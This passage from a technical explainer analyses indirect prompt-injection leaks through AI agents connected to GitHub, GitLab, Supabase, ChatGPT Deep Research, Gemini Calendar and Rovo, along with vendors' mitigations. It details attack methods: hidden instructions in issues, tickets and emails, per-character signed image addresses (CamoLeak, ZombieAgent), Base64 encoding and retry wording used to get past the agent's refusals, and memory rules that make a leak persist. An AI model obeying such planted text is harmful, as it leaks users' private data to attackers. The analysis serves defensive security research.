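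Invariant calls the attack a "toxic agent flow", meaning that an indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. The term covers more than the three-part combination, because the harm can be something other than a leak, such as running malicious code. Invariant distinguishes it from tool poisoning, which requires a compromised MCP tool. Close inspection can reveal a poisoned tool, but reading all the code of GitHub's server would not have revealed this attack, because the instructions came from an issue and every function worked as intended.

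### A flawed architecture or a careless user

Invariant concluded that the server's code was sound, that the problem was architectural, and that GitHub alone could not fix it by patching the server. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* likewise described everything as "working as designed".

Many commenters on the forum Hacker News blamed the user instead. In the thread *GitHub MCP exploited*, losvedir argued that an assistant with an access token can do anything the token allows, whatever the user says the token is for. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens that cover only selected repositories. If the token had covered only the Pacman repository, Claude could not have read the private ones.

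Critics also faulted the automatic approval of tool calls. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but according to Invariant, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. heise online wrote that the attack depended on "a certain recklessness", which it considered quite likely. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) also names permissive settings and a token with blanket access as the causes, but the planted text it describes, about a bug fix, is not the text Invariant used.

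The removal test gives each side some support:

| What is removed | Would the demonstrated leak still have happened? | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| The token's access to private repositories | No | Unpublished security findings in the public repository, if the token covers them |
| Automatic approval | Only if the user approves the calls anyway | Everything, if the user approves out of habit |
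| Use of more than one repository in a session | No | Unpublished security findings in the public repository |
| Writing to public repositories | No | Anything the assistant can read, if the chat window displays images or links |

The token's broad access is a more likely root cause than automatic approval. GitHub enforces a token's limits no matter what the model does, whereas a confirmation prompt works only if the user reads it and refuses. DevClass notes that heavy users of an assistant get so many requests that checking them all becomes a burden. A request to read a README does not look alarming among dozens of others.

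But the critics' remedy is hard to apply in practice. Commenters in the same thread described facing 20 to 30 separate permissions, failing to find the right combination and creating a token with access to everything. Another could not work out how to create a token that covered his own repositories but not those of his organizations. GitHub's guide to the hosted version of the server presents a login page as a simpler alternative to tokens. Beurer-Kellner agreed in the thread that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but said people want general assistants that they don't have to grant access to one repository at a time.

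Invariant's claim that GitHub could not fix the problem alone is also too strong for this attack. The issue, the private files and the pull request all passed through GitHub's server, so the server could have kept track of them. One commenter, bloppe, suggested that the server ask for confirmation whenever the model tries to write to a public repository. The claim is more convincing if the private data comes from another company's server, because GitHub's server would then handle only the issue and the pull request, and could not detect that the latter contained private text.

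### One repository per session

Invariant proposed a rule that limits an assistant to one repository per session. Software between the assistant and the server blocks any call whose repository name or owner differs from those in an earlier call. With this rule, Claude would still have read the Pacman issues in the demonstration, but the software would have blocked its first attempt to open a private file, even with the token's access unchanged.

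The rule has much the same effect as a single-repository token, but the user can switch repositories in the next session without creating a new token. Both sides were therefore recommending nearly the same restriction and disagreed mainly about who should apply it.

The rule blocks a good deal of ordinary work, although Invariant writes that it preserves "full functionality within authorized boundaries". An assistant could not copy a fix from one repository to another, update a library together with the programs that use it, or summarize the week's issues across a team's projects. It also could not compare two public repositories, even though this would put no private data at risk.

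The rule also does not cover every leak. According to GitHub's reference documentation on pkg.go.dev, even a public repository can contain private material, such as draft releases, unpublished security advisories and alerts that include a leaked password or key. An assistant that followed instructions planted in an issue could copy an alert into a pull request in the same repository. A search that returns results from many repositories at once also needs separate handling, because the rule compares the repository named in each call.

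Such a rule could also prevent some leaks that involve no attacker. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes assistants that created new public repositories to show reviewers screenshots of private work. But those assistants worked from the command line, so a rule that checked only calls to GitHub's MCP server would have missed these leaks.

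Invariant sells software that enforces the rule, and its report recommends two of its own products and invites readers to become customers. The company credits the discovery to a separate security analyzer, which it offered through an early access program. Selling such tools gives Invariant a reason to say that GitHub's patches and careful use of tokens cannot solve the problem. But its demonstration does not depend on that claim, and the company published the full record of Claude's actions. DevClass considered tools of this kind helpful but incomplete.

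### What GitHub has changed since

Akhilesharora found no public response from GitHub to Invariant's report, and no CVE number. But GitHub has added several protections to the server, some of which would have stopped the demonstration.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning calls that involve public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials, and blocking them by default. GitHub described the scan as protection against prompt injection but acknowledged that it "won't stop non-secret data leaks". A salary or a plan to move abroad has no recognizable format, so the scan would not have blocked Invariant's pull request.

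In December, GitHub (2025) started removing hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. This also would not have removed the text of Invariant's planted issue, because anyone who opened the page could see it.

The same release added lockdown mode, which an administrator or user has to turn on. In public repositories, it hides from the assistant any text written by someone without push access, the right to change the repository's files directly. The attacker had no push access, so lockdown mode should stop this attack at the third step. DevClass called a similar filter, proposed around the time of Invariant's report, "interesting but crude". Issues exist largely so that strangers can report problems, and an assistant in lockdown mode cannot help with those reports.

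Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tested lockdown mode on GitHub's own public repository. The server returned an issue by someone without push access in full when lockdown was off, and returned an error when it was on. It also returned an error for an issue whose author probably had push access, because the tester's token lacked permission to check. The mode therefore suits people who work on their own repositories better than people who read other people's. Aikido (2026) reports that versions before 1.0.3 could misidentify who had push access and let an attacker's text through.

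Users can also stop the assistant from publishing private data through the server by running it in read-only mode. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) quotes GitHub's documentation, according to which this mode disables every write tool, even one the user has explicitly turned on. Claude could then have read the private files but not opened the pull request that leaked them. However, read-only mode also prevents the assistant from proposing code or answering issues.

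Users are still responsible for limiting their tokens' permissions. GitHub (2026) announced in January that the server would hide tools that an older "classic" token does not permit. This reduces clutter and failed calls but does not limit a token that permits everything.

GitHub worked with its parent company, Microsoft, on a more selective protection. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which uses Invariant's attack as an example, describes an option that makes the server label its results. The server labels an issue in a public repository "untrusted" and a file in a private repository "private". Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line assistant, can combine the labels of everything in its context window and refuse to post publicly once both labels are present. This blocks the demonstrated leak while still allowing work across several public repositories, which Invariant's rule forbids.

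The labels had appeared by 18 May 2026, according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026). They only describe the data and have no effect unless the assistant's application enforces them, so Invariant was right on this point. In Copilot CLI, enforcement is experimental, off by default and limited to some tools.

### The same leak without a user at the keyboard

In July 2026, GitHub's automation product leaked data in the same way. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team write instructions for an AI agent, which then runs whenever a specified event occurs in a repository. Levi's *GitLost* describes how the security firm Noma Security attacked a workflow that ran when an issue was assigned. The firm planted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automatic process assigned the issue, the agent read the README of a private repository and posted its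 contents in a public comment.

No user was present to confirm anything, so nobody had clicked "Always Allow." GitHub had safeguards against this leak, but Levi got past them by varying the wording until one added word changed the model's response. The workflow needed read access to the organization's other repositories (InfoQ, *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, 2026), so the critics' point about broad access still applies. GitHub had not documented the problem when The Next Web's *'GitLost'* appeared that month. According to GitHub's page on lockdown mode, the mode prevents attacks of this type, in which a stranger's issue triggers a workflow.

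*GitInject* (2026) tested a workflow that any commenter could start by mentioning the programming agent Cline. An issue disguised as a routine diagnostic request made the agent list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. The paper recommends letting only members and owners start the agent. That would stop an outsider from carrying out the attack alone, but a member might still ask the agent to look at the outsider's issue.

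### GitLab Duo and CamoLeak

Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found two related leaks that read-only mode would not have stopped. In both, the data left through images in the chat window, so the assistants did not have to write anything to a repository.

Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published four days before Invariant's report, is about the assistant on GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. Mayraz hid instructions in a public project, using invisible characters in one version and white text in another. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes the general problem on GitHub, where a project's maintainer sees the formatted page but an agent usually receives the raw text behind it.

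When a user asked Duo an ordinary question about a file in the public project, Duo followed the hidden instructions. It opened a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) in one of the user's private projects, encoded the code changes and put them into an image's address. GitLab's software was supposed to make answers safe to display, but it processed each one line by line as it arrived and let the image through. When the browser requested the image, it sent the private code to Mayraz's server. Varonis later used a similar delay in Microsoft's Copilot. Legit Security reported the problem on 12 February 2025, and GitLab stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point outside gitlab.com.

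Willison (2025), in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, called this another example of the "classic" image leak. CamoLeak, which Mayraz found in GitHub Copilot Chat that June, was more unusual because GitHub already had a strict content security policy. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains how he got around it. He hid instructions in a pull request description, using GitHub's feature for invisible comments. Copilot could read whatever the user could, so the instructions could make it fetch material from private repositories. But the browser would load images only from GitHub's own domains.

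GitHub displays outside images in ordinary documents through a server called Camo. When someone publishes a document with an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a Camo address that includes a cryptographic signature. Camo fetches the image only if the signature is valid. A model cannot calculate the signature, so it cannot write a valid Camo address that contains a secret.

Mayraz got GitHub to sign the addresses in advance, one for each letter and symbol, all leading to his own server. He included this list in the hidden comment, along with instructions for Copilot to spell out the private text by displaying the matching images in order. A 40-character key required 40 images, each a single transparent pixel. Every request passed the browser's policy and Camo's check, and the order in which the requests reached his server revealed the text. He also had Copilot add a random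 number to each address, so that the browser would request the image for a repeated letter again instead of loading a stored copy.

In the demonstrations, Copilot leaked the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project and the result of a search for keys to Amazon's cloud service. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an 8 October entry in a database of AI harms, classifies the case as an "AI Incident", but Legit Security describes only its own tests and mentions no victim.

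To fix CamoLeak, GitHub had turned off all images in Copilot Chat by 14 August 2025. Removing the signed addresses would have been harder, since anyone can get them by publishing a document with an outside image. Turning off images does not by itself stop an earlier version of Mayraz's attack, in which Copilot put the private text into a link that the user had to click.

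## Supabase MCP server: a support ticket read with full database rights

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a leak in which a company's secret keys appeared in the attacker's support ticket. The tickets were stored on Supabase, a service that hosts databases for app developers, and the keys leaked through Supabase's MCP server. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, noted that this server, like GitHub's, can fill all three roles by itself. It can bring in text that customers wrote, read private tables, and write to a table that customers can see.

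### Three users of one database

General Analysis demonstrated the attack on an example support system, so no real customer lost any data. Tansive, an open-source project for running AI agents under fixed policies, later replayed the attack to test a defence. In its description, the `support_tickets` and `support_messages` tables held conversations with customers, and the `integration_tokens` table held confidential API keys.

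Three parties used the database, each through a different role, which is a named set of rights. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, from a company that sells software for controlling agents' access, lists their rights:

| Who | Role in the database | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, who is the attacker | `anon` | Create a ticket and write messages in it |
| Support agent | `support` | Read and answer tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
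| Developer's AI agent | `service_role` | Run any SQL on any table |

The AI agent was part of Cursor, a code editor in which a language model can write code and call tools. The attacker needed only the public support form. In the message, they asked a support bot a harmless question and added a separate block of instructions for Cursor's agent. In that block, they asked the support bot not to respond to it and urged the agent to act quickly and reply with only a brief acknowledgement, supposedly to save tokens. A short reply would also give the developer less to notice.

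When the developer asked Cursor to show the latest open ticket, the agent looked up the database schema and fetched the ticket's messages, which brought the planted text into the context window. The model then issued two more SQL commands. The first read every row of `integration_tokens`, and the second added a new message to the ticket containing those rows. The attacker refreshed the ticket page and read the tokens.

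Tansive writes that support staff were using Cursor, while Pomerium writes that a developer was. The attack works the same way in both cases because it depends on the role Cursor uses to connect to the database. An assistant with only the `support` role could have read the same ticket and followed the same instructions, but the database would have denied it access to the keys.

### Whether the agent bypassed row-level security

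Supabase databases run on Postgres, an open-source database system with a feature called row-level security (RLS). RLS lets a developer attach rules to a table that control which rows each role can read or change. For example, a rule might let customers read only the messages in their own tickets. If a customer's app then requests all messages, the database returns only that customer's. Because the database applies the rule, a programming error in the app cannot switch it off.

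Some jobs need every row, such as preparing invoices for all customers. For these, Supabase provides `service_role`, which is exempt from the rules.

General Analysis wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that this role bypasses all RLS protections. Supabase disagreed in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), writing that the MCP server does not bypass RLS, which remains "fully enforced". But the company added that the server may operate with higher privileges, as it did in this demonstration.

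Both descriptions are accurate. Postgres enforced the RLS rules for the roles they covered, so the customer could not have read the keys through the app, but the agent's role was exempt by design. Supabase's description helps someone checking whether Postgres or the MCP server has a bug that breaks RLS. General Analysis's is clearer for a developer who turned on RLS to protect a table of keys and wants to know whether the agent can still read that table.

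According to Pomerium, Supabase's documentation warns developers never to expose a service key to customers. The attacker never saw the key but could influence the agent that was using it, which made the agent a confused deputy.

### Removing the ticket text, the rights or the writing

Without the planted text, the agent would have displayed the ticket and stopped. But hiding support tickets from the agent would still leave it exposed to untrusted input, because a typical app stores customers' text throughout its database. On Hacker News, the commenter saurik gave the example of an attacker who puts instructions in the second line of a shipping address. Any query that returns the address could then start the attack. Willison's further examples, in a copy of the discussion on the news site frontpage, were comments, feedback forms, error reports and the browser details that websites record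 about visitors.

Taking away the agent's privileged read access would also have stopped the demonstrated leak. With the `support` role, the agent could not have read the keys. However, it could still have read other customers' tickets and written to the attacker's ticket, so the attacker could have asked for those customers' messages instead. David C's rule would limit the agent to the customer's own rights while the ticket was in its context window. This would also protect other customers' messages, but the agent could not look up anything else a developer might need to solve the customer's problem.

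Without write access, the agent could have read the keys but not put them in the ticket. Removing write access protects everything in the database, including other customers' messages, from leaking this way, but it doesn't prevent leaks through channels outside the database.

The full rights therefore explain why the leak could include the keys, and the writing explains how they reached the attacker.

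### What the server's settings prevent

In read-only mode, Supabase's server runs SQL as a Postgres user that cannot change data. The database would reject the command to add a message even if the planted text led the assistant to send it. According to Supabase's project page, the mode also disables other tools that make changes, such as the one that deploys small programs to Supabase's servers. An attacker might otherwise have used such a program to get data out.

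Developers can also restrict the server to one project or turn off groups of tools. The table compares these settings with two precautions that Supabase recommends.

| Setting or precaution | Would it have stopped the demonstrated leak? |
|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Yes, because the agent could not have written to the ticket |
| Access to one project only | No, because the tickets and the keys were in the same database |
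| Database tools turned off | Yes, but the agent could not have read the ticket either |
| Manual approval of every tool call | Only if the developer had noticed the unexpected commands and refused |
| Development database with invented data | Yes, because it would contain no real keys |

Manual approval is more likely to stop the leak here than in some other cases, because an agent asked to show a ticket has no reason to read a table of keys. But approval fatigue is a risk here too, and Supabase warns that an attacker may try to hide part of a command off screen.

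Supabase still calls prompt injection the "number one concern" in read-only mode. It gives the example of a planted instruction to select and output personal information about all users. The agent could follow that instruction without writing to the database, which would put the information in the context window and perhaps on the developer's screen.

At that point the attacker has received nothing. To leak the data, the agent needs another way to send it out, which Supabase's example does not include. In the copy on frontpage, Willison recommends read-only mode but warns users not to combine the server with tools that can send email or make web requests. Another commenter suggested that an internal tool might display the agent's answer as a web page, in which case an image could carry out a little data. Supabase's concern is therefore justified for any assistant with a second tool that can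 send data out, as programming assistants commonly have. A read-only database connection would not leak the keys if the agent had no other way to send them out.

### Similar reports on Neon and Heroku

During the July discussion, someone from Tramlines linked to the firm's report of an attack similar to the Supabase one, on the MCP server of Neon, another company that hosts Postgres databases. Willison called it "the exact same vulnerability", because a user could give Neon's server both read and write access. Another commenter pointed to a Tramlines report on Heroku, a platform for running apps, and complained that nobody had cared about it.

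Heroku (2025) announced a remote version of its server on 25 June, describing it as a centrally managed, secure alternative to servers that run on the user's computer. Central management can make logging in and updating safer, but it does not prevent prompt injection.

Neon added a read-only mode on 29 December 2025, but it works differently from Supabase's. According to Neon's documentation, the mode restricts which tools are available but not the SQL they run, so the tool for running SQL can still insert, change and delete rows. An agent in this mode could therefore still have written the keys into the ticket. To prevent this, Neon tells users to connect through a database role with restricted permissions.

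A developer switching between the two services could easily assume that "read-only" means the same thing in both. Neon also advises developers to use a development copy with anonymized or sample data, which would protect the real data even if they misunderstood the setting.

### Supabase's response

Supabase's first public answer came from an engineer posting as gregnr in the Hacker News discussion *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (8 July 2025). He said the company had added several protections a few weeks earlier. The documentation now encouraged read-only mode, and the server wrapped the results of every SQL query in text that discouraged the model from following instructions in the data. Supabase had also written automated tests to check that the attack did not work on less capable models.

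According to the engineer, the published attacks stopped working after these changes, even against Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model. This is good evidence that the changes block those attacks but weaker evidence that they would block new ones, and he acknowledged that the changes were only mitigations.

The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting vulnerabilities or answered Supabase's messages. A private report could have given Supabase time to warn customers before the attack became public, but Supabase had no complete fix to prepare. The method was also not entirely new, as another commenter said he had described a similar attack on Supabase a few months before. The complaint is the engineer's account, and Supabase's longer response in September did not repeat it.

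That response was published on 16 September. Its author had first wanted to argue about how General Analysis had set up the server. He then realized that many "vibe coders", people who build apps mostly by telling an AI what they want, work directly on their production database, which holds real customers' data. They often work alone and have no security team to stop them.

Supabase said it knew of no reported case of a customer's data leaking through MCP. A theft by the demonstrated method might be easier to notice than the Slack leak, because the stolen keys would remain in the ticket unless someone deleted them. But the people Supabase was most worried about would also have trouble investigating and reporting a theft. A commenter in July had made a similar point about users who connect MCP servers with full rights. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of how often this has happened.

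Supabase also said that the warnings around query results and the classifiers it tested for detecting dangerous content reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It concluded that developers should never connect AI agents to production data and should instead use a development database or one with anonymized records. For developers who run the whole system themselves, including the model, it recommended CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the actions.

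The advice not to use production data is sound, but it rules out the task in the demonstration. A developer can't read a real customer's latest ticket in a database of invented records. Supabase intends its server for building and testing apps, which implies that the developer should read the ticket some other way. People who want an assistant for customer support still need a safe way to give it real tickets.

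Supabase also leaves out untrusted input when it restates the three-part combination. It first gives Willison's version correctly, but then lists the parts as a language model, the ability to call tools, and access to private data. An agent that reads only its own developer's text would match this list, even though no stranger could plant instructions for it.

### What has changed since

In its September response, Supabase said that it had never offered a hosted MCP server but planned to. Supabase (2025) launched one on 3 October, just over two weeks later. Users no longer had to install software or create an access token by hand, and they could connect web-based assistants such as ChatGPT. But when they logged in, they had to grant the assistant all permissions or none.

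In July 2025, Willison asked Supabase to be more explicit about prompt injection and wished its documentation warned against using the server with a production database. By May 2026, the documentation did both. Its example of an attack is a malicious support ticket, and it calls the text around query results "not foolproof".

Supabase recommends read-only mode but still doesn't require it. The server address in Supabase's dashboard and documentation includes settings that make the server read-only and limit it to a single project, but the sample configuration on the project page omits both. A user who copies the sample therefore gives the server write access and, according to Supabase, lets it reach every project in the account.

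Some later changes help with related problems. On 30 April 2026, Supabase (2026) released a version that adds advice about RLS when the agent lists a database's tables. This may lead developers to protect tables they had left open to ordinary users, but it does not restrict an agent whose role is exempt from RLS. Supabase also offers a separate server that connects an app's own users through the app's ordinary interface. Supabase planned for it to use the app's existing permissions and RLS rules, so an agent acting for a customer should reach only what that customer can.

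More precise permissions have taken longer. The engineer said in July 2025 that Supabase was working on tokens that would let users choose which services a model could reach and whether it could write. On 10 August 2026, Supabase (2026) began offering tokens with limited permissions to a small group of users. These tokens did not yet work with the MCP server, so anyone who needed a token for it still had to create one with access to the whole account.

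The server's tools have become easier to connect. Supabase's *Developer Update* (2026) describes a ChatGPT integration with 29 tools, including one that runs SQL. ChatGPT can also search the web and connect to other services, so data may still leak through those routes even when database access is read-only.

### Two model contexts with code between them

In the July discussion, the commenter tptacek argued that Supabase was putting the protection in the wrong place. He compared the warnings around query results to cleaning up a stranger's program and then running it with full rights, which he said had never worked. He proposed using one model context to read tickets and another to run database queries, with ordinary code between them enforcing fixed rules about what could pass. Cursor has only one context, so he considered connecting it to a production database "insane".

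In the demonstrated attack, the first context would receive the planted ticket but have no database tools. It might be allowed to output only a ticket number and one of a few categories, such as "billing" or "login problem". If the model followed the attacker's instructions and output a request for the keys, the code would discard it because it did not fit the permitted format. The second context would receive only the number and category, so it would never see the customer's words. The attacker could still make the model choose the wrong category.

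The protection depends on how narrow that output is. A free-text summary from the first context could contain the attacker's instructions, and the second model might follow them.

Saurik objected that adding more agents would reduce the risk, not eliminate it, because an attacker who can trick one agent can get it to send a malicious message to the next. This is a serious problem if the component in the middle is another language model. But tptacek meant code that treats the model's output as unpredictable and drops any output that breaks the rules, including some harmless answers.

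Saurik's point about shipping addresses is harder to answer. Customers' text also enters the second context whenever a query returns it, so keeping tickets out does not keep out all untrusted input. A designer could send the query results to the developer's screen as plain text, without showing them to the model. Alternatively, a commenter called esafak suggested letting the model choose only from a list of approved queries. The list could omit any query that reads `integration_tokens`.

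Both options limit what the assistant can do. A model that never sees the results cannot use them to decide what to look up next, and one with a fixed list cannot answer a question that nobody anticipated. In reply to esafak, another commenter guessed that eliminating prompt injection this way would also eliminate about 90% of what was new and useful about the model. The loss would probably be much smaller for sorting tickets than for investigating an unfamiliar bug.

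## Connected mail, calendars and work files in ChatGPT, Gemini and Rovo

An assistant that sorts mail needs access to the user's real mail, whereas a developer can test a programming assistant on a database of invented records. By 2025, ChatGPT users could connect Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and other services in a few clicks. ChatGPT could also open web pages, which it requested through OpenAI's servers, so an attacker who could make it open a web address no longer needed the victim's browser to send out the victim's data.

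### A request the employer cannot see

In most of the image leaks, the victim's browser contacted the attacker's server, so an employer who filtered web traffic could in principle have seen or blocked the request. When the assistant's provider fetches the address instead, the request goes straight from the provider's data centre to the attacker. *ShadowLeak*, a report from the security firm Radware, explains that web gateways, monitoring software on the user's device and browser policies all miss such a leak. The user doesn't see it either, because the chat window does not display the request.

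Radware demonstrated this with Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in February 2025. Deep Research spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. The user can let it search both Gmail and the web. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker sends the user an email about a company restructuring. It contains instructions for the assistant, which the attacker can hide with white text or a tiny font.
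2. The user asks Deep Research to go through the day's mail for anything about a new employee.
3. The agent reads the attacker's email and a genuine email that contains an employee's name and home address.
4. The model follows the instructions. It encodes the name and home address, adds them to a web address that supposedly belongs to a personnel service, and calls its browsing tool.
5. OpenAI's server requests that web address, and the attacker's server records it.

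OpenAI's image check from 2023 did not cover the browsing tool, and Radware found no comparable limit on where the tool could go.

Radware's advisory *ShadowLeak* (18 September 2025) calls this the first zero-click prompt injection in ChatGPT to leak data from the provider's side. The route was not entirely new, because in the May 2023 demonstration with WebPilot and Zapier, the data also left through a tool that fetched web pages, without the user's browser. But WebPilot was another company's plugin, whereas the browsing tool in Deep Research was OpenAI's own.

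An employer can still inspect the attacker's email when it arrives. Radware suggests removing invisible text from mail before the assistant reads it, but has more confidence in software that checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request. Radware was recruiting testers for a product to protect agents when it made these suggestions.

### How Radware got past the agent's refusals

The first versions of the email failed. The agent refused a direct instruction to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email presented this as the user's own request. It later accepted the task but treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it.

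The researchers then asked the agent what tools it had and learned the name of the one for opening web pages. They added that name to the email, along with an instruction to keep trying if a request failed. Some requests now reached their server, but often without the personal data. The agent would not put a readable name and home address into a URL, so the researchers told it to convert them to Base64 first, claiming this was for security. Base64 is a standard way of writing data with a limited set of characters, and anyone can reverse it. Radware thinks the software that carried out the request treated the result as a harmless string.

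The finished email worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not say how many it ran. The agent's refusals made the attack harder to prepare but no less reliable once ready, because an attacker can test emails on a private account before sending a working one to a victim. The agent also displayed part of its reasoning, which showed the researchers where each version had failed.

Radware reported the leak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the firm, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware describes only its own tests and mentions no theft.

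### Addresses that ChatGPT could not change

OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them. ChatGPT refused to add anything to an address, even when told to. Like the restriction on Claude's fetching tool, this was meant to stop the model from writing private data into an address. An email could still contain a link to the attacker's server, but opening that link would reveal only that ChatGPT had read the email.

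Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, one of the ShadowLeak researchers, got past the rule. His email listed prepared web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. It instructed ChatGPT to find some private text, convert it to lower case and spell it out by opening the matching addresses in order. ChatGPT never altered an address, but its choice of addresses revealed the text. Sending the name "Zvika Doe" took nine requests. CamoLeak had used the same idea with images.

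The list has 26 + 10 + 1 = 37 addresses. Each request tells the attacker which of the 37 the model chose, so it carries at most

log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits,

where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. A secret of 20 characters takes 20 requests, which together carry up to about 104 bits. In ShadowLeak, a single request could have carried all of it.

The rule therefore slowed the leak but did not limit the total that could get out. The delay hardly matters for a six-digit login code, which takes only six requests. A long document is better protected, because 10,000 characters would take 10,000 requests, which OpenAI could notice or limit more easily. Converting the text to lower case also loses the capitals, so stealing a mixed-case password would require 26 more addresses, but still only one request per character.

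Requests can arrive in the wrong order, so Babo also prepared separate addresses for each position in the text. One address then meant "*a* in the first position" and another "*a* in the second position". A secret of 20 characters needs 740 addresses, 37 for each position. Each request carries up to about 9.5 bits, of which 4.3 identify the position and the same 5.2 as before identify the character.

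A longer list of addresses can also make the leak faster. If the attacker prepares an address for every pair of characters, the list has 37² = 1,369 entries and leaking the 20 characters takes ten requests. In general, a choice among *N* addresses carries at most log₂ *N* bits. The rule is therefore weaker when a stranger can give the model more addresses.

### From one leak to a lasting one

One version of ZombieAgent continued in new conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by separating ChatGPT's memory from its connectors. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory in that chat, and it would not open an attacker's address that came from memory.

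Babo found that the first restriction worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. He put instructions in a file, and when the user shared it, ChatGPT saved two rules to memory. Under the first rule, whenever the user wrote something, ChatGPT would find a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions. Under the second, it would save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The prepared addresses stayed in the email, so the restriction on addresses from memory did not apply. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's instructions before it answered the user.

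Another version of the attack could spread because ChatGPT sent email addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker's server, which automatically sent the same planted email to each address. ChatGPT did not need permission to send mail because the server sent it. In an earlier attack by Greshake and colleagues, a mock assistant forwarded the planted message itself.

Babo reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, whose reviewers reproduced it four days later. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. The attack became public on 8 January 2026, the date of the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). Radware's own account describes demonstrations but no victims.

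### OpenAI's index of public addresses

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter rule but did not say whether it was the December fix. According to *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT may automatically fetch an address only if an independent web crawler has already found it on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a user's secret. If the crawler has not recorded an address, the agent has to try another website or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

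OpenAI decided that a list of trusted websites would not be enough. Trusted websites can redirect visitors to untrusted ones, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that users might stop reading them. OpenAI applies the same protection to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

ZombieAgent's list would fail this check if the attacker had made the addresses up, but an attacker can publish the pages first and wait for the crawler to index them. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger points out that a larger blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that someone could extend the code to thousands of pages. OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this weakness.

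Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. An attacker with one page per character could then no longer send a word with a repeated letter. However, Babo's list uses separate addresses for each position, so the agent never has to visit the same one twice. A 20-character secret would require 740 indexed pages, which is achievable for someone willing to prepare a website.

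As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also trusts any address in the user's own message. If so, a user who pasted a stranger's text, as in Samoilenko's clipboard attack, could approve the attacker's whole list of addresses without noticing. Rehberger still calls the rule a significant improvement, and it clearly is, because an attacker can no longer extract a whole email with one automatic request.

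His last concern was that some OpenAI developers might not know about the rule or use it. That April, PromptArmor reported a leak from OpenAI's Codex through a Google Form, which suggests he was right to worry. The web address in that attack contained private mail, so no crawler would have seen it before.

### A calendar invitation and a new event

A rule about web addresses does not help if data can leave through the connected service itself. The security company Miggo demonstrated such a leak with Gemini and Google Calendar. The attacker sent the user an ordinary invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions took effect only when the user asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether Saturday was free, and Gemini read the calendar's events, including the invitation.

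Following the instructions, Gemini summarized the user's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, and created a new event with the summary in its description. It then told the user that the time was free. Miggo writes that the attacker could see the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations", and so could read the summary there without running a server.

Miggo does not list those configurations. The attacker needed some access to the user's calendar, which a colleague is more likely to have than a stranger. People who share a calendar can usually still hide individual meetings, but Gemini's new event presumably had the calendar's usual visibility. An attacker without shared access might have told Gemini to add them as a guest, as in the earlier example with a mailbox and a calendar, but Miggo did not demonstrate this.

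According to Miggo, Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious prompts. That model missed this prompt, which resembled a plausible user request. Aim had written the EchoLeak email in a similar way. The new event, unlike an invisible image, stayed in the user's calendar, where the user might have found it.

Google confirmed the finding and mitigated the vulnerability before SiliconANGLE published *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* on 19 January 2026. Miggo does not explain what Google changed. The Hacker News reports a related warning from the security firm Praetorian, which had shown that an assistant's hidden instructions could leak through form fields. Praetorian warned that data may leak through any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to. Anyone reviewing a calendar or ticket tool therefore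 also has to check who can read what the tool writes.

### Rovo's web search setting

Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, searches Jira, where teams track work as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. It can also search connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a ticket-management guide that contains hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organize the team's tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to a URL on the attacker's server, and opens that URL without asking for approval. If the user returns later, the chat shows suggested ticket changes and no sign of the leak.

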